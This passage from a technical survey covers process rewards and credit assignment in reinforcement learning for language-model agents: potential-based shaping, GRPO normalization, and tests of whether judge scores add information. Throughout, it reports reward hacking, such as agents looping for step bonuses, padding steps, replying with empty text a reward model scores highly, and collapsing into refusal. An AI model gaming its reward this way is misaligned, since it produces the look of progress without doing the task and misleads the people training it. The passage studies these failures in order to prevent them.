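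Training can also change response length and step boundaries. In the ExpRL experiments, about 98% of the original model's solutions contained the heading marks that separated steps. After training with step scores, many solutions had only one mark or none, which left the judge with few separate steps to score. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the limit on response length, because responses had grown until many reached it and lost their reward. A run without the limit kept the marks, but it used a different version of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Tool calls are safer step boundaries than marks the agent writes itself, because the environment has to execute them.

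*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model trained mainly with outcome rewards, gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs. Steps were hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step was correct was also hard, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labeling didn't scale. Finally, using a learned PRM led to reward hacking, and retraining it took extra resources. The report still describes PRMs as useful for ranking answers and guiding search, but not worth the overhead in large-scale reinforcement learning.

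An agent's tool calls largely define its steps, but judging the value of each step is still difficult, as the disagreement between human and continuation labels shows. Fixed rules like those in TRCA remove the need to retrain a judge, but an agent can also learn to satisfy a rule without making progress.

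## How segment scores enter the training update

An agent that earns a bonus for every correct step can raise its reward by repeatedly reopening the same file. If training adds 0.05 to the outcome reward each time, 20 reopenings earn as much as a passing repair. The problem comes from summing the scores, and other uses of the same scores avoid it.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this in 1998 with a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding toward a goal and didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) gives a small example in which each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If each move toward the goal also gets a bonus of 3, one move forward and one move back add up to +1. An agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one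 that finishes.

Gao and colleagues saw the same exploit in math training, where one solution's step scores summed to 146.42, largely from short steps with no useful content. Many of these steps scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but nothing limited their number. Accuracy on the MATH problems fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2%.

Averaging the scores doesn't close the loophole. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies learned to split simple operations into many tiny ones when their reward included the share of correct steps. Rewarding each milestone only once stops the accumulation, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that such bonuses can still change the ranking of attempts.

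### Rewarding the change in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus. Their alternative gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each move toward the goal. Moving back now subtracts an extra 3 from the reward, so moving forward and then back totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

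Over an attempt with $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't influence that. The same sum taken from any later state shows that, for every policy,

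$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s),\qquad V'(s)=V(s)-\Phi(s),\qquad A'(s,a)=A(s,a),$$

where the primes mark quantities under the new reward. The best policy therefore stays the best, and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal, even if the potential is a poor guide to progress. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, single moves around a loop may still earn a positive bonus. What the agent can't do is raise its total by going around again.

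For the guarantee to hold, the potential may depend on the state (for a language-model agent, normally the history so far) but not on the action being credited. The bonus must use the same discount as the task reward, and if there is no discounting, every attempt must eventually end. In tasks of finite length, the final potential must also be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. Suppose a failed repair starts with a score of 0.4, and a judge gives it a final score of 0.9 because it looks finished. If training keeps the 0.9, the failed attempt earns a bonus of +0.5 for looking good, whereas if training sets the final potential to zero, every attempt gets −0.4.

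Sources disagree about potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* says the guarantee survives, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. Much depends on whether training subtracts the same number when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived. If it does, the terms cancel. Scoring each attempt from start to finish with one frozen copy of the judge keeps the two numbers equal.

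### One set of scores, four sets of credits

The scores here are the true chances of success in the bug repair: 0.4 at the start, then 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The next table shows the credit for each step of the successful attempt, including the outcome reward of 1. In the first two credit columns, a step's credit is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end.

| Segment | Scores as rewards | Changes as rewards | Immediate change only | Score as baseline |
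|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right file | +3.5 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Makes a wrong edit | +2.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reads the failed test | +2.6 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Writes the repair that passes | +2.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

If the scores themselves are the rewards, a step's credit depends heavily on how many steps follow it. If the rewards are instead the changes in the score, summed to the end of the trajectory, the later scores cancel and the step's credit is $R-\Phi(h_t)$. Subtracting the score $\Phi(h_t)$ from the outcome $R$ as a baseline gives exactly the same credit, so potential-based shaping used this way adds no information to the policy update beyond what a baseline provides.

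Shaping still changes the reward, and it is guaranteed to keep the best policy the same only if its conditions hold, including a correctly set final potential. A baseline doesn't change the objective, so it needs no such guarantee.

Using only the immediate change marks the wrong edit as a mistake even when the attempt succeeds, which neither of the safe methods does. However, like bootstrapping from a critic, it lacks the safe methods' protection against bad scores.

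Implementations often depart from the theorem in other ways. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) starts from shaping terms for each token, but under GRPO these reduce to one bonus for the final response. A bonus that varies between final responses violates the condition on final potentials, so it can change which response is best. *TACO* (2026) writes its process signal as a change in potential and acknowledges that this offers no end-to-end guarantee, partly because GRPO normalizes the rewards afterward.

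### Small bonuses in all-fail groups

As with SWE-TRACE's rubric scores, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a tiny bonus as influential as success. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, and a judge gives them bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.011.

| Bonus | Minus the mean | Normalized | Normalized, with bonuses ten times smaller |
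|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.015 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.02 | −0.005 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.03 | +0.005 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| 0.04 | +0.015 | +1.34 | +1.34 |

When every attempt in a group fails, shrinking the bonuses shrinks their standard deviation by the same factor, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. If the fourth attempt had succeeded and earned 1.04, the standard deviation would be 0.44, and the same differences between the failed attempts would count about 40 times less. The weight on the bonus therefore works as intended in mixed groups but has no effect in all-fail groups, unless the bonuses are so small that the tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero becomes significant.

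In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a search agent a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount for declining to answer. When training started without demonstrations, a reward of just 0.05 for declining produced an agent that declined 99.9% of the time and answered nothing correctly. Without that reward, the agent reached 49.3% accuracy. The researchers don't attribute the failure to normalization, and declining has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of a correct answer is below 5%. But normalization probably made the problem worse, because in a group of eight with seven wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would.

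### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, July 2026) tests how a small dense bonus behaves under GRPO. The study has 74 preregistered arms (training runs with different settings), three of which were unfinished. The title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprise wouldn't just stay in a dark, fully predictable room.

At each step, the agent predicted a few features of its next observation, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program checked the prediction and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The bonus was the change in this score:

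$$r_{\text{pred}}(t)=\lambda\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}),\qquad\lambda=0.1.$$

These bonuses telescope, so they could change an attempt's total reward by at most 0.1, compared with a reward of 10 for success. The policy-invariance theorem for potential-based shaping doesn't apply, even though the formula has the same form, because the score depends on what the agent writes and not on the state alone.

The normalization made the bound on the total bonus irrelevant. Wang's training code treated each step as a separate sample and normalized over all steps in a group of four attempts, up to 200 values. It therefore divided by the spread of the individual bonuses, which kept fluctuating even though their sum was small. In groups where all four attempts failed, the advantages reached 5 to 9 in magnitude, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

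On ALFWorld's household tasks, runs with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all collapsed to nearly zero success when they kept the bonus and the standard normalization throughout, with no other safeguard. The two larger models reached 34.4% and 40.6% success before declining. By the end, the agents predicted their observations perfectly but used all 50 steps without solving the task. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time.

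Wang attributes the collapse to a feedback loop. In all-fail groups, the bonus drives the update and favors predictable behavior, which leads to fewer successes and so to more all-fail groups. In the two runs that logged the share of all-fail groups, that share rose to 100% as the success rate fell to zero.

The main evidence for this account comes from experiments that remove one component at a time. The next table shows how often 4-billion-parameter agents from the first training seed succeeded on 140 ALFWorld tasks.

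| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no bonus | 42.9% |
| Bonus | 0.7% |
| Bonus, no division by standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No bonus, no division by standard deviation | 57.9% |
| Bonus, all-fail groups dropped | 40.7% |

Removing only the division prevented the collapse. The bonus brought no measurable benefit, since the run without it scored 5 points higher, which is within the noise. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 left the advantages about the same size, and all three runs collapsed, as expected from the algebra. Runs with groups of 8 and 16 attempts also collapsed.

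Results with other algorithms suggest that the division within groups causes the collapse. GiGPO, which adds comparisons at shared states but keeps that division, collapsed. PPO with a critic, leave-one-out averages and a method that normalizes over the whole batch did not collapse with the same bonus. These were single runs, so they are better evidence about collapse than about which algorithm performs best.

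The agent's control over the bonus also mattered. When Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers of the same variance, success fell to 23.4% but not to zero. Random bonuses add noise, whereas the agent could earn the prediction bonus by making its surroundings easier to predict.

Once an agent had collapsed, removing the division didn't restore its performance within 50 updates. Phasing out the bonus worked only if the phase-out finished during the early improvement. The run that did this ended at 40.1%, while one with a slower schedule ended at zero.

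The bonus also reduced success in WebShop, from 60.0% to 0.5% in a small version of the store and from 28.5% to 0.5% in the full one. Removing the division in the small store brought success back to 57.5%. The explanation fits WebShop less well, because WebShop gives partial scores and groups in which every attempt gets exactly zero don't form in the same way. Wang argues that the bonus dominated the spread of rewards in another way, but the runs didn't record how much of the spread came from the bonus. In a third environment, a synthetic puzzle, the 1.7-billion-parameter model barely beat random actions even without the bonus, so the bonus couldn't have reduced success by much.

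Most of the runs that test the mechanism use one seed, and all the comparisons use one model family, one kind of bonus and, on ALFWorld, a quarter of the usual training budget. Differences of 5 or 10 points are therefore uncertain. The fall from over 40% to zero is less uncertain because it recurred across model sizes, coefficients and group sizes.

### The same signal as a separate loss

A score or its underlying label can also train the model without being part of the reward. Wang kept the task reward unchanged and added an auxiliary loss, a second training objective that raises the probability of given target text. The target was the correct prediction, which the program could write once the next observation was available. Group normalization is not applied to this loss.

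Success rose from 42.9% to 68.6% with the first seed. To test whether learning to predict the environment caused the gain, Wang also trained on placebo targets with the useful content removed.

| Target of the extra loss, 4-billion-parameter model | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 42.9% |
| None, with extra updates on the same data | 48.6% |
| Correct predictions | 68.6% |
| Correct predictions, shuffled among steps | 81.4% |
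| Unrelated words in the prediction format | 87.1% |
| Unrelated words without the format | 67.9% |

The three placebos averaged 78.8%. With a second seed, correct predictions gave 57.9% and shuffled ones 67.9%, compared with 40.7% with no extra loss. The content of the predictions therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain. Wang suggests that the extra loss acts as a regularizer, steadying training whatever its content. Random noise of similar size in the gradient didn't help, so the gain depends on having some target text, though apparently that text doesn't have to be correct.

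The ranking of the placebos is uncertain because most of these scores come from one seed. On ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar settings, the average gain from correct predictions over three seeds fell from 15.4 points to 7.9. On WebShop, correct predictions raised success by 3 points with one seed and lowered it by 14 with another.

The extra loss became risky at 8 billion parameters. Two of three runs with correct predictions collapsed to zero. The third reached 85.0%, compared with 45.0% for the baseline, and a run with shuffled predictions reached 79.3%. Keeping a signal out of the reward avoids the normalization problem but doesn't guarantee stable training.

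Wang tested only one signal, which is too little to support the conclusion that the way a signal enters training matters more than its content. Predicting the next observation well is not the same as making progress on the task, so a process reward model's scores might carry useful information where these predictions did not. Tests of other signals, including rewards computed from continuations, also need a placebo. Without one, a 26-point gain would have looked like proof that the predictions helped.

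### Combining process and outcome terms

The simplest way to keep a small bonus small is to skip dividing by the standard deviation. Xiang and colleagues similarly used changes in their judge's step scores directly as advantages, without group normalization. Dropping all-fail groups also prevented collapse in Wang's experiments, but those are the groups where step scores could add the most.

Another approach normalizes the two terms separately before adding them:

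$$A=\frac{r-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}+w\,\frac{p-\mathrm{mean}(p)}{\mathrm{std}(p)},$$

where $r$ is the outcome reward, $p$ is the process reward and $w$ is a weight. The weight now works in every group, including all-fail ones. But the process term keeps the same overall size even when the differences behind it are trivial. With $w=0.1$, the four bonuses in the earlier example would get about −0.13, −0.04, +0.04 and +0.13, whether they differed by hundredths or by millionths.

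Wang tested a version of this with the process term capped at 0.1. It didn't collapse, but the two seeds scored 27.9% and 32.1%, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for their baselines. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) got better results in math. In *Stop Summation*, their version of GRPO with separate normalization performed about as well as three other algorithms for the first 150 updates, though they still preferred leave-one-out averages.

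#### Caps, gates and schedules

Gao and colleagues tried two ways to limit the sum of step scores. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so good steps get zero and bad steps get a negative score. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. The sum from any step onward then equals that step's original score plus the outcome, so adding later steps can't raise the credit of earlier ones.

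| Reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Plus summed step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.4% |

Both methods removed the damage, but together they scored less than a point higher than training on correct answers alone. Delta also takes the difference in the opposite direction from Ng and colleagues, so their theorem doesn't cover it. A step the model scores too high still gets too much credit.

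Discarding negative scores can bring back the cyclist's problem. One of Wang's runs rewarded increases in prediction accuracy and ignored decreases. The agent could then collect the bonus repeatedly as its accuracy rose and fell, because the decreases no longer canceled the increases. It succeeded on 32.1% of tasks, about 11 percentage points below the baseline.

A gate can instead ensure that a correct attempt always outranks an incorrect one. *Cliff* (2026) considers giving the part of a wrong solution before its first mistake a fraction $\lambda$ of the credit that a correct solution gets. A long wrong solution could then accumulate more credit than a short correct one. To rule this out, it is enough that

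$$\lambda<\frac{L_{\text{cor}}}{L_{\max}},$$

where $L_{\text{cor}}$ is the length of a correct solution and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length. The measured ratio was about 0.3. Making sure that padding never pays requires a much smaller $\lambda$, and the main experiments set it to zero. Like the similar rule in SWE-TRACE, this gives no protection when every attempt fails.

The process term can also fade out during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with a fixed weight on a judge's process reward. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. Compared with outcome rewards alone, the average score on three kinds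 of task was about the same (0.568 versus 0.559), and the gain over the untrained model on a fourth was larger (0.141 versus 0.050). The schedule has to end before the agent learns to exploit the process reward. Wang's slow schedule ended too late and failed.

#### The minimum over steps

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of step scores with the minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

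$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(p_t,\dots,p_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a process reward model scores the four steps of the repair 0.8, −0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Summing the scores from each step to the end gives 1.6, 0.8, 1.3 and 0.7, so the wrong edit in the second step gets positive credit from the good steps after it. Using the minimum instead gives −0.5 for the first two steps and 0 for the last two, and extra good steps can't raise any of these values.

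Training a 7-billion-parameter math model on summed step scores collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model's average over five benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training on step scores alone, but using their minimum instead of their sum, raised the average to 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from training on final-answer checks.

Using the minimum delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. At update 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to give empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you". The process reward model scored these highly because it couldn't detect that no solution would follow. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of the 5-point advantage over outcome rewards came from nine more correct answers on one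 set of 40 problems, but two other models also improved, by 2.7 and 3.8 points.

Doubling the weight on the process reward made training unstable again, even though some answers were checked. In a run with another 7-billion-parameter model, long, repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check at update 361, and training collapsed within five updates.

Taking the minimum makes more sense for a math solution, where one wrong step often ruins the answer, than for an agent that can undo its mistakes. In the repair example, it penalizes finding the right file as much as making the wrong edit, and it gives no credit for reading the failed test or writing the repair that passes.

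## Testing on recorded trajectories whether segment scores add information

Before using segment scores in training, researchers can use recorded trajectories to test whether the scores contain information missing from signals that are easier to obtain. The test doesn't require training an agent, but it does need several attempts at each of many tasks, the verifier's result for every attempt, and a score for every segment from a process reward model or an LLM judge.

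A segment's score can predict whether the attempt will succeed or how much the segment changed the chance of success. Training needs the change as its credit signal, but a score can predict outcomes well without capturing it. Suppose a judge gives every segment 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.1 on hard ones. Its scores will match the outcomes closely, but the wrong edit in the bug repair will get the same score as finding the right file. A group-based method also can't use these scores to compare attempts at a task, because they are the same for every attempt.

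### Cheap explanations for an accurate score

We test what a score adds by giving a prediction model other information about the segment, called controls, and then checking whether including the score improves its predictions. Each control rules out one simple explanation for the score's accuracy.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Success rate of other attempts at the task | The score reflects how hard the task is |
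| Position of the segment | The score rises or falls over every attempt, good or bad |
| Length of the segment and of the attempt so far | The score rewards or penalizes length |
| Tool-error flags | The score reflects error messages that a few lines of code could detect |
| Value estimate trained on outcomes | A critic could learn the same thing from the verdicts alone |
| Final outcome, if the judge saw the ending | The judge worked backward from the result |

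The success rate should come from attempts that the test doesn't otherwise use. If the average includes an attempt's own result, the control contains part of the outcome being predicted.

Position and length matter because successful and failed attempts often differ in length. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a collection of 1,000 tool-using attempts at 200 tasks, failed attempts were longer in three of the four sets of tasks. Late segments in such data come disproportionately from failures, so a score that fell with every turn would look accurate. The exception was the fourth set, which ends an interaction as soon as the model writes something other than a tool call. Length was also a weak guide to success in *DeployBench* (2026), where agents install and run research software. The two models with the longest attempts averaged about 58 steps and did worse than one that averaged 44.5. But failed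 runs spent more time retrying installations and builds, so a count of repeated commands would be a useful control.

An LLM judge's scores can drift with position in the trajectory. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a judge score unfinished software repairs against rubrics every ten steps, using one attempt at each of 500 tasks. Between step 10 and step 100, the average score rose from 0.431 to 0.852, although the final outcomes were the same throughout. The log loss, which measures how badly predicted probabilities fit the outcomes, rose from 0.755 to 3.514. A constant guess of 50% would have had a log loss of 0.693. Using the changes in this score as step rewards in training would, on average, have rewarded the agent just for continuing. Yao and colleagues compare attempts at the same task after the same number of steps, so that any shared drift cancels out.

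*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models with a baseline whose score only rises with position. It used five simulated environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop, and measured error as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and true progress. The baseline's error was 0.540. Prompted LLM judges had errors between 0.322 and 0.424, and one trained critic had an error of 0.738. The paper defined true progress in expert attempts as the share of steps completed, and its failed attempts consisted of random actions with zero progress. A judge could therefore beat the baseline mainly by telling purposeful attempts from random ones.

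A control trained on outcomes can be simple. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) used an off-the-shelf text encoder to turn each action and tool output into a vector, and fitted simple classifiers to about 33 labeled attempts at a single task. On other attempts at the same task, the best classifier for each combination of benchmark and agent ranked a success above a failure 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Several of these classifiers averaged all the vectors in an attempt, so they ignored the order of its steps. A judge that separates successes from failures within a task may therefore still be unable to locate the step that mattered.

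These classifiers read whole attempts, including the endings. A fair control for a segment score must use only the part of the attempt that the judge sees. That control also needs its own controls. For example, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares probes of an agent's internal activations with a baseline that uses only the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns.

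### Log loss and conditional mutual information

The basic test has five steps:

1. Score each segment with the trajectory cut off at the segment's end.
2. Divide the tasks, with all their attempts, into a training part and a held-out part.
3. On the training part, fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the controls.
4. Fit the same kind of model with the score added.
5. Compare the two models' log loss on the held-out tasks.

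If attempts at the same task appeared in both the training and test data, the models could learn which tasks are easy instead of what the score means. Each attempt should also have the same total weight, or long attempts will dominate the results.

For $N$ predictions with probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $R_i$ of 0 or 1, the log loss is

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_i\big[R_i\ln p_i+(1-R_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big].$$

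Let $C$ be the controls and $S$ the score. A model that gives the exact probability of success for every value of $C$ has an expected log loss of $H(R\mid C)$, the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the controls are known. Adding the score reduces this to $H(R\mid C,S)$. The difference is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(R;S\mid C)=H(R\mid C)-H(R\mid C,S),$$

which is zero exactly when the score carries no information about the outcome beyond the controls.

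Fitted models are never exact. If $e_C$ and $e_{C,S}$ are the extra log loss that each model incurs through its own errors, the expected gain is

$$L(C)-L(C,S)=I(R;S\mid C)+e_C-e_{C,S}.$$

A crude model of the controls therefore inflates the gain. If success falls steeply after turn 40 but the model can only fit a straight line, a score that tracks position will seem to add information. Overfitting the larger model reduces the gain and can make it negative.

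A gain near zero is weak evidence that segment scores add nothing unless the test could have detected a real gain. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, checked this by adding artificial scores of known strength to their data. When an artificial score was as accurate as their best judge and nearly independent of the controls' prediction, the test detected it in all 30 trials. When the correlation between the score and that prediction was 0.37, the test detected it in only 18 of 30 trials, and at 0.61 in none.

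#### Shuffled scores and clustered intervals

Another check is to shuffle the scores between attempts at the same task, keeping each score at its original position, then refit the second model and record the gain. The shuffled scores keep their relation to task difficulty and position but lose any relation to the individual attempt. The real gain should exceed nearly all the gains from shuffled scores. It is best to swap an attempt's whole sequence of scores, because a judge that scores one segment highly often does the same for the next. Shuffling each segment separately would destroy this pattern and make chance gains look smaller than they are.

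When all the attempts at a task failed, swapping their scores doesn't change how well the scores match the outcomes. Recorded outcomes therefore can't show whether a judge ranks those attempts correctly.

The segments of an attempt share one outcome, so treating those of a 60-turn attempt as independent could make the standard errors too small by a factor of almost eight. Attempts at the same task also resemble one another. Resampling whole tasks at random with replacement, with all their attempts and segments kept together, allows for both. The spread of the gain over many such resamples gives an interval clustered by task.

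### Two judges with the same accuracy

This example uses invented numbers. Judge A marks each of 4,000 segments as good or bad. The segments form four groups of 1,000, and half of the 4,000 come from successful attempts.

| Group | Success rate | Marked good by judge A | Success rate if marked good | Success rate if marked bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, early segment | 90% | 90% | 90.2% | 88.0% |
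| Easy task, late segment | 70% | 70% | 71.0% | 67.7% |
| Hard task, early segment | 30% | 30% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| Hard task, late segment | 10% | 10% | 12.0% | 9.8% |

Within each group, a good mark from judge A raises the success rate by only two or three points. The judge looks more useful when the groups are pooled, because 70.9% of the segments it marks good then come from successful attempts, compared with 29.1% of those it marks bad.

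Judge B has the same overall accuracy, but in every group it marks 70.9% of the segments from successful attempts as good and 29.1% of those from failed attempts. The next table gives the log loss if the models recover all these frequencies exactly.

| Information in the model | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Score | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Task difficulty and position | 0.468 | 0.468 |
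| Task difficulty, position and score | 0.468 | 0.413 |

Used alone, each judge's scores reduce the log loss by 0.090. When added to a model that already includes the controls, judge A's scores reduce it by only 0.0004 and judge B's by 0.055. Judge B's result would count as positive if its gain also exceeded nearly all the gains from shuffled scores and its clustered confidence interval excluded zero.

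### From the outcome to the change in value

Even judge B's scores may assign credit poorly. Suppose an attempt goes wrong at turn 5 and the judge marks every segment from then on as bad. Those marks predict failure even when task difficulty and position are held fixed, but at most one of them identifies the mistake.

The control that addresses this is the value just before the segment. Given everything up to the end of segment $j$, the average outcome is $V(h_{j+1})$. If the judge has seen nothing later, it follows that

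$$\mathbb E\big[R-V(h_j)\mid V(h_j),S_j\big]=\mathbb E\big[V(h_{j+1})-V(h_j)\mid V(h_j),S_j\big].$$

The left side uses only recorded outcomes and the value before the segment, and the right side is the change we want to predict. If the values are exact, a score that improves on $V(h_j)$ must therefore contain information about what happened during the segment.

A critic's values are estimates. If they don't reflect the mistake at turn 5 but the judge's scores do, those scores will seem to show a new change in every later segment. Adding the judge's scores for earlier segments to the controls removes much of this effect, because a repeated low score then adds no new information.

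A stricter version of the test also includes the critic's estimate after the segment. If the score adds information to the estimate from before the segment but not to the two estimates together, it may be accurate, but bootstrapping from the critic could supply the same credit without a judge.

The gains in these tests will usually be small. If half of all segments raise the chance of success from 50% to 55% and the rest lower it to 45%, a score that perfectly separates the two groups reduces the log loss by only 0.005. With one segment from each of 1,600 independent attempts, the average gain would be about twice its standard error. A test on a few hundred trajectories could easily fail to detect a score that is useful for training. A process reward model that over-credits wrong steps, a problem Agrawal and colleagues found, may also show little gain because it gives nearly every segment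 the same high score.

### Judges that have seen the ending

When a judge scores all 60 turns in one call, its input includes how the attempt ended. It may give early turns lower scores because the last test failed, which would make those scores look more predictive than they are. The final outcome cannot be used to control for this if it is also what the scores are meant to predict. One remedy is to rescore each segment with everything after it removed. Another is to run new continuations from the end of each segment and test whether the scores predict their success rate, controlling for the original outcome.

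Yan and colleagues measured how much knowing a result can change a judge's apparent accuracy. Their agents wrote regression tests for unfixed bugs in seven Python repositories. Such a test should fail now and pass once someone fixes the bug. A developer can immediately see whether the test runs and fails, but needs the real fix to tell whether it fails for the right reason. The study therefore used the visible result as a control and had the models predict the hidden one, which was positive for 208 of 1,255 attempts.

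Accuracy here is measured as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure. A 32-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.728 when given only the trajectory and 0.831 when also given the visible result. The extra 0.103 came from information that the evaluators already had.

The judge that was given the visible result still seemed to add 0.056 to a control model that included that result and the attempt's cost. When Yan and colleagues added the original judge's score to the control model and let that score's effect vary with the visible result, the interval for the remaining gain included zero. A control model can therefore fail to remove leaked information if it uses that information too crudely.

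Showing the real fix to the judge had no clear effect. The gain was 0.016, and its interval included zero. Xiang and colleagues similarly found that a reference solution barely changed a judge's accuracy on code, although it helped greatly in math.

### What the 32-billion-parameter judge added

Yan and colleagues' main experiment is the closest published version of the incremental test, although the judge scored whole attempts instead of segments. In the table below, "cost" means tokens, time and turns, and the behavior counts include files read, searches made and tests run.

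| Controls | AUC without the score | AUC with the score | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible result | 0.668 | 0.820 | 0.043 |
| Visible result and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 | 0.038 |
| Visible result, cost and behavior counts | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.028 |

The gain in AUC was 0.050 with the first two controls, and its interval ran from 0.013 to 0.095 when the researchers refitted the models on every resample. Four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters added 0.014 to 0.023, and all their intervals included zero. The larger judge did better than each of them in direct comparisons on the same attempts. A 27-billion-parameter judge from another model family added 0.049, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

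The results from Yan and colleagues don't support well their conclusion that simple counts can recover most of what the judge adds. The gain in AUC from the judge's score fell from 0.050 to 0.020 when the controls included the counts, but the counts raised the control model's AUC by only 0.001. The gain shrank because adding the counts made the model that included the score worse, which suggests overfitting or counts that mean different things in different repositories. The score's reduction in log loss also shrank by only about a quarter when the counts were included.

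The controls did not include each task's success rate, so some of the judge's gain may reflect task difficulty. The shuffle test can't rule this out, because moving scores between tasks also breaks their link with difficulty. A better check used 46 pairs of attempts by the same agent at the same task, with the same visible result but different hidden results. The judge ranked 26 pairs correctly and 9 incorrectly, and gave equal scores in the other 11. That is better than chance, but using the score to choose the best of several attempts at one task improved on the controls by only 0.006. Training with group averages also relies on comparing attempts at the same task.

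The score's usefulness also varied with the agent. It added 0.110 for attempts by the weakest agent, whose visible results predicted the hidden ones least well, but only 0.012 for the strongest. Two repositories accounted for 91% of the successes, so there is only weak evidence that the result applies to other code.

### Continuations from a restored state

Running the agent again from the same point is a more direct test of a segment's effect. Zhang sets out what such a test measures. Restore the complete state $z$ just before the segment, including the machine. In one branch, take the recorded action $a$. In the other, take an action $a'$ drawn from a stated reference distribution $q$. Then let the same policy finish both attempts under the same turn limit and verifier. The quantity of interest is

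$$\Delta=\mathbb E\big[R_{a}-R_{a'}\mid z,\ a'\sim q\big].$$

Zhang first shows that the average difference between such pairs is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$, provided both actions are possible and the branches differ in nothing else. The value of $\Delta$ depends on the reference $q$. If $q$ is the agent's own policy, $\Delta$ is the advantage, and the wrong edit in the bug repair gets −0.5. The same edit would get +0.1 if the reference were an even worse edit that leaves a 10% chance of success.

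We can test a judge by grouping segments by score and comparing the average measured change in success rate in each group. If higher scores go with larger changes at the same task difficulty and position, the score tracks credit. Individual measurements can be noisy, but averaging reduces the noise. With eight continuations in each branch and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 0.25 for one segment and about 0.018 for the average of 200 independent segments. For a given amount of compute, it is therefore better to measure many segments than to measure a few precisely, although the continuations still take a lot of compute.

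Noise in the measured changes also limits how well even a perfect score can correlate with them. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the true changes and 0.25 for the measurement error, the correlation can't exceed about 0.37. Measuring some segments more than once shows how large the error is.

If the agent never succeeds from either branch, a stronger agent could generate the continuations, as the prover does in *Rewarding Progress*. But the result would then measure progress under the stronger agent's policy.

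#### Replay noise

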